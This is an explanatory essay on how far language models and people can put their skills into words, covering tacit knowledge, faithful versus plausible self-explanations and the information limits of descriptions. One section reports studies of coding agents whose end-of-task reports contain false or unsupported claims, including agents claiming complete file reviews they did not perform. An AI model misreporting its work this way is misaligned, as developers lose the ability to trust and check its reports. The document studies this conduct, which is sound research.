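# What language models can and cannot put into words about their own skills

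## What does it mean to put a skill into words?

A skill is a reliable ability to produce good outputs on a class of tasks, such as translating letters or finding bugs in programs. People often have skills that they do not, or cannot, explain. Philosophers and psychologists call the knowledge behind such skills tacit knowledge. To put a skill into words is to write a natural-language description intended to capture it. Such a description is a verbal encoding of the skill, and producing one is called articulation when the writer has the skill. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new case because they have many skills and anyone can ask them how they do something and get an answer in fluent prose.

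### Where a language model keeps its skills

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does this with a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The text enters as numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, combines the results and passes the new numbers to the next layer.

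The multipliers are the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the strengths of the connections between the network's units. They stay fixed while people use the model. The lists of numbers that travel between the layers change with every input. Each list is called an activation, and it represents the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, summarizes the process as words going in, long lists of numbers in the middle, and words coming out. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the whole network again to produce the next one.

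Training, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and have it guess each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the network guesses well across all that text, which requires grammar, some arithmetic and a lot of knowledge about the world. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, more specific body of material, such as X-ray images. Another kind of fine-tuning uses scores instead of example answers, and rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

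Because of this procedure, a learned skill takes the form of numbers rather than sentences. In conventional programming, someone works out a rule and writes it down before the computer can follow it. Training needs no rule. The algorithm compares an output with a target and changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error, whether or not the change corresponds to something with a name. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the resulting strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word and are inscrutable even to the developers.

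A model's training text contains thousands of human explanations of long addition, and the model can write another on request. But doing a sum and describing how to do it are different tasks, and nothing in the training forces the description to match the method the model uses. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain mathematics by simulating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to calculate directly, without such hints.

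Many current models also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The written steps can help produce the answer, because each token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the text contains some of the method. But each token also came from its own forward pass, and the text does not show why coffee came up as a candidate.

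### Whether a description exists, who can write it, and who can use it

Asking whether a skill "can be put into words" can mean three different things: whether a usable description exists at all, whether whoever has the skill can produce it, or whether a reader can do anything with it. For each question, there are everyday cases where the answer is no.

Most people recognise a close friend on the telephone from a word or two. Nobody has written a description that would let a stranger do the same, and perhaps nobody could.

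By contrast, most native English speakers put adjectives in the right order but cannot give the rule, even though grammar books describe it well: opinion comes before size, size before age, and age before origin. They say "a lovely little old French clock" and wince at "a French old little lovely clock".

A driving instructor tells a learner to let the clutch up slowly until the engine note drops, hold it there, and add a little throttle. The instructor knows the correct method and can put it into words, but the learner still stalls the car.

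Confusing these leads to bad inferences. If a model gives a poor account of how it does something, a good account may still exist, since an outside investigator might write one. A reader's failure also does not show by itself whether the explanation or the reader was at fault. In *CLUES* (2022), a benchmark for learning classification tasks from written explanations, the best human teachers often reached near-perfect accuracy on a task, while the students who worked from their explanations did significantly worse on many of the tasks. The teachers may have left out part of what they knew, or they may have written down enough and the students could not apply it. The scores are consistent with both possibilities, and one would have to give the same text to a more capable reader to start to tell which is right.

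### Three yardsticks for a description

A description of a skill can be good because it matches the mechanism behind the skill, lets a reader predict behaviour on new cases, or teaches the skill. People tend to assume that a description that does one of these also does the others.

*Mechanism.* The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in *Embodied Heuristics*, wrote that a player who catches a high ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, and supposed that something equivalent goes on below awareness. To solve those equations literally, the player would have to estimate the ball's initial angle and speed, its mass and the friction of the air. On a rival account, he needs none of these quantities because he watches the ball and adjusts his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Either method would get him to the right place, but at most one of them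 is how he actually does it. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), makes the same point about simulations. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will reproduce human skill at multiplication, "but that is not how most humans multiply."

One way to judge a model's explanations is by their simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how accurately someone who has the explanations can predict the model's outputs. The paper notes that this shifts attention from what happens inside the model to what the explanation is useful for. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test simulatability by having a model read a patient's profile, judge whether the patient has heart disease and explain its judgement. A second model then guesses what the first will answer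 about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain in accuracy measures what the explanation contributed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people a similar task, asking them to predict the "robot's" answer rather than the true one, and found that explanations made their predictions more accurate.

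*Transfer.* A transfer test measures how much a description improves the performance of a reader who lacks the skill. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses a similar test, in which a student sees the teacher's explanations during training but not during the final test, so that an explanation cannot give away the answer. The student is scored on agreement with the teacher. A test of the skill itself would score the student against the right answers, and the two scores would differ wherever the teacher is wrong.

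A description of a skill can predict a model's answers and teach people the task, yet be false about how the model works. Suppose a small model judges whether three-digit numbers are divisible by nine, and gets all 900 right. An observer proposes a rule that the answer will be "yes" if the digits add up to 9, 18 or 27. The rule predicts every answer, and a child who has never done long division can learn the task from it. But suppose the model's weights encode a list of the hundred three-digit multiples of nine, and the model does no adding. The rule would then be false as an account of the mechanism. "The model matches the number against a stored list" would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone predict an answer or learn the task without seeing the list.

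If 594 is missing from the list, the digit rule is still as useful for teaching divisibility, but it mispredicts the model on one number in 900. For an input of 1,008, whose digits also add up to nine, the rule gives "yes" while the model has no entry to match. A description that gets the mechanism wrong can predict perfectly over the range where people have checked it and fail just outside it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

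A self-explanation is a model's description of how it does a task or why it gave an answer. It is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. A confabulation is a false account that sounds sincere but is made up to fit the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard statement of the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and argued that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. For that judge, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

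Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each answer, but instead highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

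Researchers therefore have to work with indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. One such measure is prediction. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. This seems necessary but, as the digit rule shows, not sufficient. The test is most informative when an explanation fails it. In one of their cases, GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were exchanged, it chose to swerve, so that principle alone cannot explain both answers.

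Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation, so a critic can always find an input on which the two give different results. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of input. How faithful it needs to be depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is correct for an engineer deciding whether to trust the model with longer numbers, but too strong for a child learning divisibility, who can use an explanation about adding digits even if the model never adds them.

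### Relying on what models write about their own work

Programmers already depend on such accounts. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, and it ends a job by writing a report. Developers often read the report instead of following the agent's steps. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent reported that its repair ensured the missing database tables would exist. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine had been discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

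Estimates of how often agents misdescribe their work vary with the method. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 proposed changes. Their automatic score relied on rough signals, such as the types of file mentioned, and missed nearly half of the mismatches that human annotators had marked in a validation sample. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agents did not open every file, and in 80% of those runs the final message claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

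Agents' reports often leave out actions even when nothing in them is false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, so this is not a fault in itself, but it limits what a reader can check from the report alone. The researchers in all these studies could compare the agent's words with a log or the code. When a model explains how it adds two numbers or judges a patient's heart, the only record to compare with its explanation is the weights and activations.

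## Why do people often fail to say how they do what they do well?

People give unreliable accounts of their own skills too, and philosophers and psychologists have studied the reasons since the 1940s. Philosophers have mainly asked what kind of knowledge a skill is, and whether it consists of knowing facts that can be put into words. Psychologists have asked people how they catch a ball or why they chose a pair of stockings, and compared their answers with experimental results.

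### Ryle's regress argument

The modern debate begins with a lecture by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked a view he called intellectualist. On this view, a person who does something intelligently first considers a proposition, such as a rule or a maxim, and then acts on it. His argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person has first considered a suitable rule, and has considered it intelligently.
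2. Considering a rule is itself an act, and a person can do it well or badly, for instance by picking a maxim that does not fit the situation.
3. By the supposition, then, the person must already have considered a further rule about which rule to consider.
4. That act needs another one before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

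Ryle also imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. He could misapply a maxim about when to use the others, too. In another example, from Lewis Carroll, a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil agrees and writes this down beside the premises, but he still cannot see that the conclusion follows, because he lacks the ability to infer one statement from another, and being given a further statement does not teach him to do that.

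Intellectualists reply that their view never needed the supposition in step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door shows that they know it opens that way, but they need not say so to themselves. Knowledge of a fact can therefore guide an action without the person first considering that fact. Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, adds that if using knowledge of facts always took further know-how, then using know-how should too, and Ryle's own view would lead to a regress.

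Newer versions of the regress argument don't assume that people consider a rule before acting. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot while reversing has behaved intelligently, although the driver didn't set out to remember. Applying the right knowledge at the right moment can itself be clever or stupid, so it seems to require know-how too. Stanley answers that automatic mechanisms select the knowledge and so end the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that such mechanisms cannot give the intellectualist an adequate account of skilled action. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, goes further and holds that an unexplained mechanism leaves the success of the performance as mysterious as before.

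I think Stanley's answer stops the regress, since a chain of rules can end in a mechanism that works without consulting any. But it also implies that however many maxims the chess player writes down, the process that picks the right one during a game is not another maxim on the list.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Stanley and Timothy Williamson set out the best-known intellectualist theory in *Knowing How* (2001). They start from grammar. "Hannah knows where the piano is" is true if Hannah knows a fact that answers the question of where the piano is. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form, so it should be true if there is some way of riding that Hannah knows is a way for her to ride a bicycle. Critics object that the pattern may be an accident of English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russian has a verb for practical know-how that is never followed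 by a question or a "that" clause.

A more serious difficulty is that someone can know a fact of this kind and still lack the skill. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way she could swim too. The beginner believes the instructor but still can't swim.

Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the relevant fact but doesn't think of it in the way the skill requires. They compare the beginner to a man who mistakes a mirror for a window and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. He knows a fact about himself, but he won't reach for water until he thinks of it as a fact about himself. Similarly, Hannah thinks of her way of riding under what they call a practical mode of presentation, while the beginner at the pool thinks of swimming only as "what that person is doing".

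Many philosophers find the notion of a practical representation obscure, and some suspect it is know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it more precise by comparing a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the system can already execute. On this account, "kick from the hip" works as an instruction for someone who can already do it, but is only a description for anyone else.

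Stanley later tried to do without practical modes by suggesting that the beginner knows only how she could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state. The philosopher Ephraim Glick replied with the case of Mary, a good swimmer who forgets how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, yet she would still drown if somebody threw her into the pool. But Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes do not solve the problem either.

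If know-how is knowledge of a fact, one might expect people to be able to state that fact. Stanley holds that in a sense they always can. He gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his moves and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer's sentence is true and he knows it, but all the information is in the demonstration, so the sentence would be useless in writing. Other intellectualists, who also treat know-how as knowledge of facts, accept that a practical concept may have no verbal equivalent. So both sides of this debate can agree that nobody learns to swim by reading a sentence, but they disagree about what a swimmer has that the reader lacks.

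### Polanyi and Collins on what resists words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on many particulars while attending to something else, as a pianist relies on finger movements while attending to the music. To describe those movements, the pianist has to attend to them, but then she can no longer rely on them in the same way and tends to stumble.

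In his earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described the rule cyclists follow to stay upright. They steer toward the side they are falling to, and for a given lean, the curvature of their path is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride.

Whether this shows that a skill cannot be described depends on what "tacit" means. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, uses the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg's distinction between a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, the person with the skill cannot state the knowledge, but an observer may be able to. In the strong sense, nobody can ever state it. Malik attributes the strong sense to Polanyi. The bicycle example, however, fits the weak sense, because a physicist has written down an accurate formula, even though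 it doesn't teach people to ride.

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not stated. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that others lack it or that it matters. Collins's standard example is a type of gas laser that laboratories were trying to copy in the 1970s. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that builders who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench. This required a long lead to the top electrode, and the laser did not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. Their lead was short, so it had low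 inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current), and the laser could work. They did not have to understand inductance to do this, and people put the difference into words only later.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Human riders cannot balance by consulting Polanyi's rule because the bicycle falls over before they finish the calculation. Collins suggests that a person with a much faster brain, or one cycling in very low gravity, could do it. Machines can already follow such a rule.

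*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by taking part. Cycling in traffic is an example, because it depends on local understandings about who gives way and what a glance from a driver means. A scientist's sense of which papers to ignore is another. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations, but they decided not to follow it up. Their reasons included its style, a journal and an author they had never heard of, and a pattern of citations that seemed too inbred. One could measure the last of these with a numerical index, but Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone could say where to set the limit.

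Of these positions, only Polanyi's strong claim and Collins's collective category imply that a complete description is impossible. Relational knowledge can be put into words if someone asks a better question or the writer is more observant. Somatic knowledge can be described accurately, but the description may be useless to a human learner. Ryle thought it always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, although people often cite him as showing that skills are indescribable. He denied that having the explanation is the same as having the skill.

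The argument that some skills are impossible to put into words is also weaker than the argument that they are difficult to put into words. Examples of people who cannot describe what they do support only the weak sense of "tacit", since somebody else might succeed. Collins has a better argument for collective knowledge, because the practice keeps changing and only someone who already belongs to the community can apply a written rule. But this rules out only a final and self-sufficient description, and a partial one can still help. For example, the physicists' list of reasons would improve a newcomer's guesses about which papers to skip.

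### Experiments on skill and self-report

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) studied ball catchers in *Implicit Knowledge and Motor Skill*. A fielder who watches a ball from its launch runs so that their angle of gaze keeps rising, but ever more slowly, and never reaches the vertical. When the researchers asked people to imagine a catch and say how this angle changed, most could not. Many could not even recognise the correct description among several just after catching a ball, and some confidently chose one that would guarantee a miss.

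The recognition test supplied the words, so a catcher who lacked only the vocabulary should have picked out the right account. Ball players are also wrong about their eye movements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they believe they follow the ball the whole time, but their eyes jump ahead of it at least once during its flight. This false belief about their skill does not stop them from catching the ball.

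Brain damage can separate a skill from the memory of having learned it. After surgery for epilepsy, a patient known as H.M. could form no new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. Many psychologists concluded that skills and facts belong to separate memory systems. The same study complicates this conclusion, because H.M. also needed a fact: somebody had to tell him what the task was before he could start. His hand movements then improved without anyone telling him how to make them.

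Arthur Reber looked for the same gap in a mental task. In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), he had people memorise strings of letters such as TPTS without telling them that the strings were generated from a "grammar", a small diagram of permitted letter sequences. He then told them that rules existed and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They got about 79% right, where guessing would give 50%, but could not state the rules.

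Later researchers disputed what this shows. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment*, had people underline the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and found that the underlined fragments accounted for their judgements. People may therefore have been using simple rules of their own, such as "it can start with TP", which they could report when asked in a suitable way, even though they could not state the experimenter's rule.

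Mathews and colleagues (1989), in *Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning from Examples*, ran a kind of transfer test on a similar task. Learners stopped at intervals to write instructions for a partner they could not see. People given only these instructions did better than chance but worse than the learners who wrote them, so the learners could put at least part of their skill into words.

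*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which people often failed to identify what had influenced their choices and answers. In one, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings on a table in a shop and gave their reasons. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind. For example, students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across all the pairs, such cues doubled the rate of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students seldom mentioned the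 word pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

In a third experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect* (1977), 118 students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a foreign accent. Half saw him act warmly and the other half coldly. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most of the others found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Some who saw the cold version believed instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

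Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often do not observe its cause. Instead, they apply a common theory about what usually causes such behaviour, which an outsider could also apply. This would explain why their reports sound sincere and reasonable, and why they are right when the theory happens to be right.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, point out that position may have affected choices only indirectly. If shoppers moved from left to right, comparing the fabric of each pair with the one before, the last pair had an advantage. A shopper who then mentioned the knit reported the comparison correctly but missed why it favored that pair. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a more general limit on Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion,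 arguing that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task and go wrong mainly when asked to explain it afterwards.

Experts leave out much of a procedure even when they are teaching it. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck and compared the lessons with a list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

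In interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer asked structured questions. Much of what they first left out was therefore what Collins calls relational knowledge, which they could state when asked. The percentages are rough because they come from only three teachers. They may also be too high, because the list of steps came from interviews and would have left out any step that no surgeon could describe.

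### When describing something makes performance worse

Descriptions of a skill can be incomplete, and in some tasks the act of describing also seems to damage the skill. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who did were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had done an unrelated task. The usual explanation is that people recognise a face by its overall arrangement, which is hard to put into words, and that the verbal description interferes with the visual memory.

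Alogna and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in more than 20 laboratories, following a plan fixed in advance. Describing the robber straight after the video lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, but describing him 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, lowered them by 16. The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. It is less clear that describing the robber harms memory. He was always in the line-up, so correct identifications would also have fallen if witnesses who had struggled to describe him became more reluctant to choose anyone.

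Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, found that written reasoning also hurt language models on three tasks of this kind: judging strings from artificial grammars, matching faces, and learning labels for objects when a simple rule had exceptions. The drop was largest on the grammars, where OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two models, but GPT-4o also did worse when told to reason first. On the labels, models that reasoned kept looking for a general rule when memorising the exceptions would have worked better.

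The parallel with people holds only partly. Liu and colleagues also tested models on three tasks where deliberation hurts people for reasons that need not apply to a model, such as limited working memory. Written reasoning did not consistently hurt the models on these tasks. Unlike an eyewitness, whose description can interfere with a fading memory, a model still has the original strings or pictures in its input while it reasons.

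Somewhat newer models showed a similar weakness. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of problems in which the model had to infer a pattern from examples. Across model sizes and levels of difficulty, the models did better when they answered directly than when they reasoned in writing first. The researchers attribute this to the models being poor at stating the pattern, and to the added text putting more distance between the examples and the answer. All the models in both studies are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The results do show that a model can classify by a pattern more accurately than it can reason about that pattern in words.

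### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

That gap looks like tacit knowledge, but philosophers disagree about whether the term fits a neural network. The case in favour rests on a definition that Martin Davies published in 1990. It requires more than behaviour that fits a rule, but the system does not have to contain the rule as a line of code. A system has tacit knowledge of the rule if, without such a line, it has an internal structure that performs the same function.

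Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must mean something. Several different sentences, for example, are about the Eiffel Tower's location.
- *Causal systematicity.* One internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a meaning. A network that memorised a separate answer for every sentence would fail, even if it never made a mistake.
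- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs that share a meaning must also share some property inside the network, which sends them all to the same mechanism.

By this test, the model that stores a list of the multiples of nine has no tacit knowledge of the rule about adding digits. Researchers can find out whether a model uses a shared mechanism or a memorised list by altering part of it and seeing how many answers change. Altering a shared mechanism should change every answer that depends on it, whereas altering one memorised entry should change only one.

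Davies himself thought that neural networks of this kind fail the third condition. They represent a word by a pattern of activity that varies with context. "Coffee" produces different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no identical pattern to trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough for related inputs to trigger the same mechanism.

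Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations until it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Then they restored activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. The results pointed to certain components in the middle layers, so they edited the weights there to make the model link the tower with Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if a single mechanism supplied the answer for the original sentence and its paraphrases.

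Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and others changed unrelated facts. A later study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the tracing method may not show where the model stores a fact. This weakens the claim about location more than the claim about a shared mechanism, which could span several layers.

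Even if Budding is right, someone who has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense may still be able to state it. GPT-J can write that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it has no evident way to report which of its components produced the word "Paris". Davies's definition also allows an observer to describe the rule after enough study of the network's internals, which makes it close to the weak sense of "tacit" that Malik describes.

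Collins and Thorne are sceptical about language models learning a different kind of tacit knowledge, the collective kind. They argue that scientists learn what to take seriously mostly by talking within small groups of experts, and that language models learn from writing, which comes later. On this view, a model appears to get cleverer when people write down what they had left unsaid. Their example is a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard problem, a game show hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In 2023, ChatGPT recommended switching even when the doors were glass and the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne suppose that the models had learned from online discussion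 of the puzzle, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

To test the idea on a new puzzle, researchers set the Monty Hall problem after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025 they gave the puzzle to 20 models, and all of them advised switching doors to win the car. They also collected 14 replies from people and counted ten of them. All ten raised the possibility that the contestant would rather have the goat.

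The contrast is striking, but the experiment is small and the choice of which replies to count matters. Collins and Thorne excluded four replies, two of them ("yes" and "no, don't change") because they gave no reason. The person who wrote "yes" gave the same advice as the models and may have ignored the goat's new value as well. The question is also ambiguous, since someone who treats it as a probability puzzle can reasonably assume that the contestant still wants the car.

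Collins and Thorne's explanation is difficult to test with any one puzzle, because they expect models to solve this one too once people have written about it. New variants are more informative, and one of their own is evidence against the explanation. Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT handled this variant perfectly. Collins and Thorne call its success puzzling, and it is hard to see what written discussion of the variant the model could have copied.

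## How much of a skill can a written description carry?

Anyone with a neural network's weights can write them down as digits. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, which at five digits each would fill some 13 million printed pages. With a few more pages explaining how to multiply and add the numbers, a person with enough time could work out the model's answers by hand. So a written description exists for every skill a network has, but there may not be one short enough for someone to read and apply.

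### The length of a description depends on its reader

An object's Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The conditional version, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input.

The same idea can apply to skills, with a reader in place of the computer. K(skill | reader) is then the length of the shortest text that enables this reader to perform the skill to a stated accuracy. If no text is enough, as with the beginner at the swimming pool, K is infinite.

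A cook can follow the instruction "make a roux", but a novice needs a paragraph about melting butter, stirring in flour and watching the colour. The cook's instruction can be shorter because the cook already knows what the paragraph explains. Newly coined words save space in the same way, once readers have learned them.

A short description that works is therefore evidence about the reader as well as the skill. Its length is only an upper limit on K, since a shorter one may exist and no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about prompts, the text that a user or developer puts in front of a language model's input. Deciding whether any prompt up to a certain length will bring a given model's error on a task below a given level is NP-complete, which means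 that no known method is fast in every case. A good description of a skill may therefore exist even if nobody has found one.

### A page of English and a small set of weights

A page of 500 English words can carry at most about 10,000 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This rough estimate assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used by one of the models discussed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023). Picking one of those tokens takes log₂(32,000), or about 15 bits, and the page has roughly 670 tokens, which gives 670 × 15 bits. The true figure is lower because most strings of tokens are not English. Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of about one bit per letter would give some 3,000 bits.

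LoRA is a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. For each weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the add-on has r × (m + n) numbers, where r is a setting called the rank. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) trained a rank-16 add-on for all the linear layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which comes to about 42 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 670 million bits, as much as 67,000 pages of text at a generous 10,000 bits a page.

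But the add-on's size only sets an upper limit on how much information the skill needs. Aycock and colleagues trained the add-on with about 1,200 pairs of translated sentences, which contain 15,600 words and punctuation marks and would fit on 31 pages. Anyone with the original model, the sentence pairs, the training settings and the same random starting values could regenerate all 42 million numbers in the add-on. It therefore cannot hold more information about the language than those 31 pages do.

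The sentence pairs are a complete description of the skill for a reader who can rerun the training. A person can read them too, but they contain no statement of what the model learned from them. The argument also doesn't work for whole models, because their training text runs to trillions of words and is longer than the 13 million pages of digits.

### Rules, exceptions and accuracy

A skill has a short description when one rule covers most cases. The rule about adding digits takes a dozen words to state and determines whether each of the 900 three-digit numbers is divisible by nine. If a model departs from the rule on one number, an exact description of its behaviour has to name that number, which takes log₂(900), or about 10 bits. Ten exceptions take about 76 bits and a hundred take about 450. If the model's answers were random, a description would need around 900 bits, as many as a list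 of every answer.

The writer can also leave out the exceptions. Dropping ten of them shortens the description by 76 bits and makes it wrong about 1.1% of the numbers. With a skill like this, the first sentence provides nearly all the accuracy. When a skill consists of many small exceptions, no single sentence adds that much, and accuracy rises only as fast as the list grows.

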